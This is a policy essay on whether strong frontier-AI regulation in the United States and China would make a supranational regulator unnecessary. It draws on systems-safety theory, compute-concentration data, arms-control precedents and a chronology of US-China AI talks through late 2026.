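# Whether strong AI regulation in the United States and China would make a supranational regulator unnecessary

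## What the claim says, and the terms needed to judge it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all the companies that build them work in the United States and China. Some people who study the subject want a supranational regulator, which is an international body with authority over states. Others think the two governments can do the job at home. They argue that if the United States and China each regulate frontier AI strongly, they will cover almost everyone who could build a dangerous model, so the world will not need a supranational regulator.

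The closest published statement of this view is Sheehan (2026), *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Sheehan expects each country to reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and writes that "the most impactful decisions will be made within the two countries". He doesn't make the full claim, because he thinks enforceable binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, which doesn't make them unnecessary. He also allows that his own modest programme may prove insufficient. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, starts from the premise that neither country can fully address the risks alone. That premise leaves some room for the claim, since both countries would be regulating strongly, and the dispute is about what, if anything, they have to do together.

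A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough machines can run the model. Training takes computing power, or compute, which people count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), set the threshold for frontier systems at training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations. Work on that scale needs expensive data centres that are hard to hide, so Belfield thought international governance could concentrate on five to ten large companies. Any such threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

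### Five premises

The step from "both regulate strongly" to "nothing above them is necessary" rests on five premises.

1. *Concentration.* Almost all frontier development happens in the United States and China.
2. *Capacity.* Each government can control what developers do on its territory.
3. *Will.* Each government will use that control, even if it fears that its rival's companies are pressing ahead.
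4. *Duration.* The two countries will keep their dominant position.
5. *Coverage.* The control that each exercises for domestic reasons will protect everyone else too.

The claim is conditional on strong control, so it takes capacity and will as given, and its conclusion depends on concentration, duration and coverage. A critic can doubt that either government will ever regulate strongly, or can grant that both do and still deny that this makes a hospital in Brazil any safer.

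These two objections overlap if Washington will restrain its companies only when it believes that Beijing is restraining its own. Strong national control would then depend on some arrangement between the two governments, so meeting the claim's condition would already require part of what is supposed to be unnecessary.

Coverage is the premise that people most easily overlook, because discussions of AI policy so often treat the subject as a contest between two players. A commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) objects to this framing, arguing that it hides most of the world's countries, which are building AI governance of their own. The objection does not refute the premise, since a country can write its own rules and still depend on what American and Chinese regulators allow. But most people live outside those two countries, and neither regulator is accountable to them.

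### Safety as a problem of control

Safety engineering offers a more precise meaning of "control" than the everyday one, which is enforcing the limits within which a system is safe. Older models explained an accident as a chain of events that began with a broken part or a human mistake. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She argued that accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces those safety limits.

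One of the paper's examples is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told to make the computer leave every setting unchanged and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the settings, so the flow stayed low, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. Every component had worked as specified. The accident came from how the components interacted, so better components would not have prevented it.

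In STAMP, a controller is any person, machine or organisation that gives orders and receives reports to keep something within safe limits. Leveson takes four conditions for a controller from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It must have a goal, a way to act on the thing it controls, feedback about that thing's state, and a model of how it works that is accurate enough to choose the right orders.

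The last two conditions are the ones that can go unmet without anyone noticing. Leveson's rule is that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators ordered a valve to move and saw a signal that it had, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve, which had not moved. A regulator is in much the same position if its only evidence that a developer carried out its safety tests is the developer's own statement.

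Before the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, the designers and operators had a false picture of the reactor. Leveson (2026) recounts in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor before a restart. The catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the test, so designers and operators went on believing that a runaway reaction was impossible. The Dutch regulators had a goal and legal powers but very little feedback, and they did not catch the mistake. Short of resources, they visited once a year, checked that the company had the right procedures on paper, and made a few spot checks.

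Controllers stand in levels, each giving orders to the one below and receiving reports from it. Leveson calls the whole arrangement a hierarchical control structure. For AI it looks like this:

- At the bottom is the model, in training or in use.
- The developer trains it, tests it, restricts what users can do with it and can withdraw it. Test results, usage logs and complaints come back up.
- The national regulator sends the developer rules, licences or an order to delay a release. It receives test reports, audits and notices of incidents.
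- The government and legislature pass the law and fund the regulator. They learn how well it works from official reports, hearings, lobbying and, at worst, accidents.

Leveson's general diagram of 2004 has Congress and the state legislatures at the top, but diagrams for other industries need a higher level. *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure* (Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues, 2020) covers merchant shipping and places the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, above the states that carry out its rules. In these terms, the claim is that AI needs only two national control structures, one in the United States and one in China, with no regulator above them.

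In mid-2026, neither the United States nor China had yet built strong control over AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap between expertise and authority in both governments. The American body that knows most about testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with the leading companies and cannot stop a release. The American security agencies have more authority but are not built for testing models. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release, mainly to test for hacking ability, but this too is voluntary. China already requires companies to register and test their models, as Sheehan points out, so its regulators have more power to act. Yet Asia Society finds no Chinese body with a clear mandate to evaluate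 frontier risks.

It is unclear how far STAMP can be trusted outside engineering. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, applied it to software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide welfare claims. With the help of city staff, ombudsmen and campaigners, they found hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, such as citizens having no way to contest a wrong decision. Their study covered only one city and one fairly simple program. For advanced AI, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, analysed how people could lose control of a system, but only for a simple structure. They left systems without a single controller to later work, and two sovereign regulators would be such a system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still lists as an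 open question whether STAMP's usefulness extends to AI at all. The method is good for finding a missing order or report, but it does not give the probability that an accident will follow.

### Two controllers, each doing its job

Even if the United States and China each had a complete and working system of AI regulation, one hazard would remain, the one most relevant to the claim.

The French psychologist Jacques Leplat, whose work Leveson takes up, suggested that accidents are most likely where two controllers act on the same process or on processes that share a boundary. At one iron and steel plant, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. Leplat found that 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage in the steel industry happened in areas where activities overlapped, although such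 areas were a small part of the whole.

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes a starker case. In 2002, as two aircraft converged over southern Germany, the onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One pilot followed the system, the other followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. If both pilots had followed the same source, whichever it was, the aircraft would have missed each other. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) develops a method for analysing this kind of accident. The method searches for unsafe combinations of orders, whereas older analysis looked for single bad ones. It checks for gaps, overlaps and mismatches in authority, among other things.

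Leveson also reports a suggestion that risk grows with the number of management levels between two groups and their nearest common manager. Washington and Beijing have no common manager. The comparison is limited, since the departments of a steelworks interfere with each other's work every day, while two regulators on different continents might rarely act on the same thing. But they do act on the same thing whenever a model released in one country can cause harm in the other.

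In a hypothetical case, an American regulator tests a new model and discovers that it can break into a patient-records program that hospitals worldwide use. The regulator orders the developer to hold the model back for 60 days while American hospitals repair the program. It tells nobody else, because news of the flaw would help attackers. On the tenth day, a Chinese regulator finishes its review of a Chinese model of similar ability. Its tests are thorough but do not include that program, and it approves the release. Two days later, criminals use the Chinese model to shut down hospitals in Ohio, Sichuan and Brazil.

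Each regulator had a goal, legal power, good feedback and an accurate picture of the model it was assessing. Each made a decision that its own government would defend afterwards. The combination of the two decisions put the hospitals at risk, and neither regulator could see both.

A defender of national control could reasonably reply that a stronger Chinese regulator would have tested for that flaw as well, and perhaps it would have. Stronger testing on both sides makes such accidents rarer, but it can't rule them out, because no regulator can test for everything that another has found and kept secret.

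### Four functions above the states

In the case as told, a warning from the Americans on the first day would have saved the hospitals, because the Chinese regulator could then have run one more test and waited. *Sharing information* is the least demanding thing that a level above the states could do, and it doesn't require anyone to have authority over anyone else.

In another version of the story, the warning arrives, and the Chinese regulator orders a delay of 20 days, which is ample for Chinese hospitals but far too short for American ones. Both sides know everything relevant, but the accident still happens because they have no *common rule* on how long to wait.

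If both regulators have instead promised a 60-day delay, each may wonder whether the other's developer is quietly supplying the model to favoured customers. A regulator that suspects this has a reason to shorten its own delay. This calls for *verification*, in which someone other than the party that made the promise checks whether that party is keeping it.

Finally, if the check reveals a breach, or the two sides disagree about whether the rule covers a new model, somebody has to settle the matter in a way that binds both. Only this last function, *deciding with binding force*, requires a supranational authority in the strict sense.

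"Unnecessary" can therefore be true of one function and false of another. Two regulators that want the same thing and believe each other would benefit from a hotline but have no need for a world regulator. If they distrust each other, the hotline may be nearly useless without verification. Someone who rejects any "level above the states" should say which of the four functions they mean. Sheehan wants the two governments to share information about emerging threats and testing methods, and treats binding agreements as a bonus. He thinks regular talks would show each side whether the other has thought seriously about a risk. Such talks would provide some feedback but fall well short of verification, and he doesn't claim more for them.

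Each function does not need its own body. Two governments can exchange warnings, agree on rules and even inspect each other under a bilateral agreement. Belfield's list of possible institutions also separates domestic regulation from a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and from a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In shipping, the rules are set above the level of individual states, which then apply them to ships.

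Even the lightest function carries security risks. Sheehan notes that working out how to test for a dangerous ability is close to working out how to build it. Under the executive order of June 2026, the American threshold for hacking ability is secret because publishing it could reveal what American cyber forces can do. In the invented case, the message that would have saved the hospitals would also have revealed to a rival state where American hospitals are weak. If Washington had sent it only to Beijing, the hospital in Brazil would still have been running the unrepaired program.

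## The case that national control in two countries is enough

Few authors, if any, argue that strong regulation in the United States and China would make a supranational regulator unnecessary. People who want governments to regulate frontier AI strongly tend to want some international arrangement too, while people who reject international rules tend to be wary of strong domestic ones. The strongest case for the claim therefore combines the first group's arguments for domestic regulation with the second group's arguments against global bodies, although the two groups made them for different purposes.

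### Who rejects rules above the states

The United States government is the most powerful opponent of global AI rules. On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. Trump also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management.

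Accounts of Trump's statement differ on one word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, says he opposes "robust regulation", while the other account has "globalist regulation". If he opposes only globalist regulation, he could still sign strict American rules, but if he opposes robust regulation, he has rejected the strong national regulation that the claim depends on. In both versions he also rejects anything that would "control and stifle" AI, so even the "globalist" wording doesn't promise strong national control.

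Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had taken the same position in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and warned that AI would not bring a brighter future if "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control". But Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that in the same speech he called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and spoke of working with Congress on a national one. That is closer to the claim that national control is enough than anything Trump said in Shenzhen, although a national framework can be strict or lax.

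The United States has not refused every joint undertaking. It signed the New Delhi summit declaration, as did China and the European Union. According to China's foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, though EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account describes no specific mechanism. Of the four functions that a level above the states might perform, the administration has clearly rejected binding decisions and probably common global rules, but it has not ruled out sharing information.

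McBride and Thierer (2025) argue more fully against international agreements in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. They first argue that nobody has settled what a "safe" or "aligned" model would be, and that research finds disagreement about it even within single countries. A global accord that limited what models can do might also limit speech that the First Amendment protects in the United States.

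McBride and Thierer also argue that an AI agreement would be harder to verify than a nuclear treaty. Nuclear treaties had the clear goal of stopping the weapons from spreading, and inspectors could watch for components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move. Checking compliance with an AI agreement would require deep access to models, datasets and code, and they think it highly unlikely that anyone would grant outsiders that access. Companies had already refused to give the first government AI safety institutes early access to their technology.

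They also expect governments to cheat. They argue that governments break their commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that authoritarian governments would never feel bound in the first place, so a treaty would hold back the United States while its rivals caught up. Their example is China's refusal to sign a nonbinding blueprint on military AI. One refusal is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and China's later endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is slight evidence against it, though a government gives up very little by signing a declaration.

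McBride and Thierer do not argue for strong domestic control. They want American companies to keep their lead, and they doubt that AI will create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, so they have little reason to want a strong regulator of any kind. Someone defending the full claim can still use their arguments about values and inspection. Their point about cheating is harder to use, because any limits on American developers that let China catch up would do so whether they came from a treaty or from Congress. McBride and Thierer think that the high cost of training the best systems "is changing rapidly", which would weaken any argument that depends on there being few developers.

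### What two national regulators could do

A better case for national control starts from the cost of training frontier models. Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no start-up, academic group or open-source group can raise the money for a frontier training run, so only the largest technology companies and their partners can do one. GPT-4 (2023) took about 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2 (2019), and Belfield thought another such jump was possible by 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million AI chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Belfield compares 5 gigawatts to the output of the largest nuclear power plants.

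Outsiders can keep watch on a large data centre even if they have no legal right to go near it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, has followed the construction of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia almost entirely from outside. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, ground clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. The researchers dated the openings from satellite images, looking for finished roofs and cooling equipment, cars parked out front, and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in a picture. They put the site's capacity at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing others.)

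If a research group can monitor a data center in another country by satellite, a government that can enter the building should be able to do much better at home. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and finding that out requires the power to demand records.

Belfield sketches what a national regulator with such powers could require:

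- A developer would notify the government before a frontier training run and assess its risks. In time the regulator might have to approve the run.
- The largest data centres would send auditors anonymised reports of how customers use their chips. Auditors could also send cryptographic puzzles to chips picked at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.
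- Independent testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could hold back its release until the developer had fixed what they found.
- A company that refused to comply could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

Each measure relies on inspectors, courts and penalties that states already have. Belfield wants international institutions in addition to this regime. Someone who believes that strong regulation in the United States and China is enough would stop at the national measures and ask what international institutions could add.

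On this view, a supranational regulator would add very little. It would have no police of its own, so it would have to ask the US government to stop an American developer and the Chinese government to stop a Chinese one. A government that agreed could have acted without being asked, and the regulator could not force one that refused. The United Nations Security Council can issue orders that bind states, but the United States and China can each veto them, and neither is likely to join a new body that could overrule it.

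A supranational regulator would also be slower to act in an emergency. Suppose testers find that a model already in public use can help people attack power grids. A national regulator could order the developer to withdraw it the same day. An international body would first have to get the evidence from a government or company reluctant to share it, persuade its members of what the evidence shows, and then ask the national regulator to give the same order. Any member with a stake in the model could delay this process or demand something in return for its support.

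A supranational inspectorate would also increase the risk of leaks. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had yet reached the security level at which it could probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, let alone a capable state's intelligence services. With staff from dozens of countries, the inspectorate would give those services more people to recruit and more computers to break into. Leaked test results could do harm even if nobody stole a model.

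This is a strong argument against giving a world regulator final authority. It is weaker against arrangements with less authority, because it is based only on an institution's power to compel. In the hypothetical case, the warning that would have saved the hospitals did not require a vote and could not be vetoed.

The argument also depends on how few developers there are and which countries' laws apply to them, and both vary with the part of the industry measured.

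### Chips, owners, models and companies

The most commonly quoted figures are for installed computing power. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent. (GPUs are the chips that run most AI, and a cluster is a large group of them working together.) The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of clusters, so these shares are rough. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, warn that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because coverage is limited and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

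Epoch has since used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from this database, last updated in November 2026, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The earlier method measures the clusters standing at a given date, while this one measures the chips delivered over several years. The two nearly agree on the American share, which makes it more believable.

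Third countries together had about 10 percent of the world's AI compute in the 2025 data and have about 18 percent in the newer data, which is more than China's share. By the newer measure, the United States and China host a little over four-fifths of the total, so "almost all" is an exaggeration. Whether control by these two governments is enough depends largely on who uses the rest, and a good deal of it may belong to American companies with data centres abroad.

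Smuggling makes China's share harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total and eight times what the Horinger site held in August 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that is one sign of smuggling. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres outside China, which Epoch AI described as generally permitted under the American export controls then in force.

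These numbers weaken the idea that frontier developers are easy to find, because satellites can spot a data centre but not a crate of servers. They are less of an argument against national control itself. The smuggling is a failure of American export policy, which tries to govern what happens in another country. The Chinese government can require any company in China to declare its chips, including smuggled ones.

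The gap between the two countries is wider at their largest data centres than in their national computing capacity. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Horinger, a Chinese site, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but Colossus 2 must already have more than a million.

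Ownership seems to support the claim more than location does. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so the US government has some control over their chips wherever they are. The similarity between this figure and the 72 percent of compute located in the United States is a coincidence. The ownership data omit some chips and compare the rest by rated speed, which can differ from speed in use.

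Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. This mostly helps regulators, because they can get information about a training run from both the developer and the company that rents out the chips, and check one account against the other.

The most relevant measure for the claim is the computing used to train the leading models. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up, by country, the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database. As of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The database includes only models that Epoch considers notable, and the totals don't measure how capable a particular model is. Still, they suggest that chips in third countries have so far been used for other work, or to train models for American and Chinese companies.

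Epoch counts six leading AI companies in China, which together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. China also has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. Yet *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China's AI models as level with those of the "G7+", its term for the G7 economies and their partners. The study rates the G7+ as dominant in both semiconductors and cloud computing.

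Other analysts would put American models ahead of Chinese ones, not level with them. But if the two are even roughly level, a country's share of compute is a poor guide to whether it can build powerful models. Supporters of the claim therefore cannot dismiss third countries just because together they have less than a fifth of the chips. A better argument is that those chips are split among many countries, so no single one is in China's position.

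Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. But within China, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, at least on rated performance, after Nvidia's official exports paused. That makes Chinese developers more dependent on a company that Beijing can give orders to, which would help a strong Chinese regulator.

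The present distribution of AI computing power also depends on policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States let Nvidia sell China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. American officials can increase or reduce the concentration on which the claim relies by changing a licensing rule.

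### The bottlenecks in Taiwan and the Netherlands

Further up the supply chain there are even fewer companies, but the most important ones are in neither country. Nvidia designs its chips and has other companies make them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers three parts of the leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, supplies two of them. It makes the advanced wafers from which the processors are cut and does the packaging that joins each processor to its memory. The third part is the memory itself, a fast type called high-bandwidth memory. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, which alone sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a chip.

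Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes, which Epoch AI describes as the 5-to-7-nanometre class, and has very little high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026, and Epoch expects it to have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia. Whoever controls these few inputs strongly influences who can train a frontier model.

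Belfield compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls, keeps a list of goods that have both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. If governments have been able to restrict trade in goods made by that many companies, they should find it easier to restrict advanced chips.

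The comparison supports the view that control is possible, but it is weaker evidence about who would exercise that control. Belfield uses it to argue for international institutions modeled on nuclear ones. Many governments worked together to create nuclear export controls, and the companies at the narrowest points of the AI supply chain are subject to Taiwanese and Dutch law. China claims Taiwan as its territory, but Chinese laws do not apply there. The United States has considerable influence in both places and has used it to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China. That influence is still weaker than authority over a company at home, because a friendly government can refuse.

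Supporters of the claim can reasonably answer that the two regulators don't need to control chip-making, since they can regulate the developers directly. An American regulator that can block a release doesn't need ASML's help to do so. The location of the bottlenecks doesn't weaken the argument as long as every frontier developer works in the United States or China.

Neither the American nor the Chinese regulator would have legal power over a developer in a third country that tried to build frontier AI, so the obvious way to stop it would be to cut off its chips. The United States could do some of this alone, because Nvidia is American. But if the developer designed its own chips and ordered them from TSMC, Taiwan would have to block the order, and if it tried to build its own factory, the Netherlands would have to block the sale of chipmaking machines. Keeping frontier AI within the two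 countries would then take an agreement with at least two other governments. Such an agreement need not create a world regulator, and export officials regularly reach similar ones. But it would set a common rule that no government could make alone, which is already one of the functions of supranational governance.

The two countries are not self-sufficient either. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supplies, counting a disruption in Taiwan. The United States, in turn, depends on China for materials that go into chips and data centres. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, so Beijing could put pressure on American developers by restricting exports, much as Washington has done with chips. Either government could use these powers to obstruct its rival's industry without knowing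 anything about the safety of the rival's models.

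## The case for an agreement between the two and nothing above it

In the hypothetical case of the two releases, hospitals shut down because two competent regulators decided separately. Someone can accept that such accidents will happen and still see no need for a world regulator. If the problem is between Washington and Beijing, the two governments can handle it through a bilateral agreement, without a separate body above them.

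Supporters of this middle position concede that strong national control is not enough by itself. An agreement between the two governments would still address what opponents of global institutions tend to care about most, because nobody outside those governments could give either one an order.

### Why two might manage better than many

An agreement between two governments is easier to manage than one among twenty, which involves 190 separate relationships. Any of the twenty could also hold up a deal to win an unrelated favour. Two governments can more easily keep sensitive information secret, which is important for details such as a weakness in hospital software.

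So far the United States and China have shown little of this speed. They held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 and first agreed on a sentence about it six months later. Formal discussion then lapsed, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. Either country can stop a two-member arrangement by staying away, whereas a large forum can keep working while two of its members quarrel.

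A two-party agreement also lets each government rely on its own intelligence services, which it usually trusts more than an outside inspector whom a rival might deceive or recruit. American and Soviet negotiators designed their arms treaties on this principle. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each side checked on the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors also watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, without any international organisation taking part.

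Satellites can find the large AI data centres, but inspectors would have to go inside. The missile treaties are a less reassuring precedent for this step, because an inspector who gets close enough to a rival's model to test it properly may be close enough to steal it, a risk that doesn't arise when counting missiles. A host government might therefore prefer a neutral inspector who reported only whether the developer had kept its promise.

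### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The most encouraging precedent for a bilateral agreement with no regulator above it comes from the American and Soviet navies. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Either side could have mistaken such an accident for an attack.

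The United States and the Soviet Union began talks in October 1971 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement the following May. The short, practical agreement requires captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, signal their manoeuvres, and not point guns or missile launchers at those ships or shine searchlights on their bridges. Each government gives a few days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on reports of incidents, and officers from both navies meet every year to review complaints. The agreement does not limit either side's ships or weapons. Serious incidents became rarer after it was signed, and the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

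In Leveson's terms, two controllers who shared a boundary set up a common rule and a feedback channel without a common manager. Supporters of the middle position want almost exactly this for AI, though the two cases differ in important ways.

When a captain breaks the rules at sea, the other side sees it, so verification takes almost no effort. The other side would not see a regulator approve a model after a careless test. Navies can also order their captains to follow the rules, whereas the American government still relies on voluntary arrangements with developers. If both countries had the strong control that the original claim assumes, they could give developers binding orders too, but violations would still be harder to see than those at sea.

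The agreement also depended on rules set above the level of the two states. It requires captains to follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, and the version then in force came from a conference that the International Maritime Organization, under its earlier name, convened in 1960. The two navies needed no supervisor, but their agreement built on a rulebook that most seafaring countries already followed, and no such rulebook exists for frontier AI.

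### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but issued no joint statement. The United States said the two sides had discussed AI safety and risk management, and that its delegation had raised China's misuse of AI. In its own account, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance. Neither government announced a common rule or a way to send warnings.

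On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which makes it the firmest one in the record. Neither government said how it would show that it was keeping its word. The commitment also does not cover software that advises the person who decides, such as a warning system that reports incoming missiles.

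Nothing more came of this until Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. According to the same newsletter article, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the talks as an attempt to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and said he expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. Beijing had not confirmed that timetable. In its own assessment, Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai judged that the meeting had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue (Fudan University, 2026).

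By September, the two countries' trade negotiators were discussing AI alongside their consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The White House published its list of outcomes a few hours later, including two on AI.

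The seventh item on the Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The American version has the same two elements, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. This discrepancy suggests that the governments' lawyers will have a hard time agreeing on the meaning of a word like "incident".

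Neither government has explained that word. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese list contains nothing about verification either.

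Bessent gave a few details of this on 10 November, in a speech reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In September, though, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

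The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three versions of what they agreed on AI have come out:

- In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. The Chinese report doesn't mention military AI or the incident channel.
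- Trump said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).
- Bessent went much further the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.

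Even Bessent's version is ambiguous, because he went on to say that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much weaker limit. It might cover only the order to start an operation, whereas a rule about any military decision would also cover a drone choosing its target. Until Beijing publishes something similar, the understanding is best treated as one side's account of a conversation.

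It is also unclear from the Chinese report whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. Brookings, the Washington think tank, still chose the title *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) for an online discussion, scheduled for 23 November, of the dialogue and the channel.

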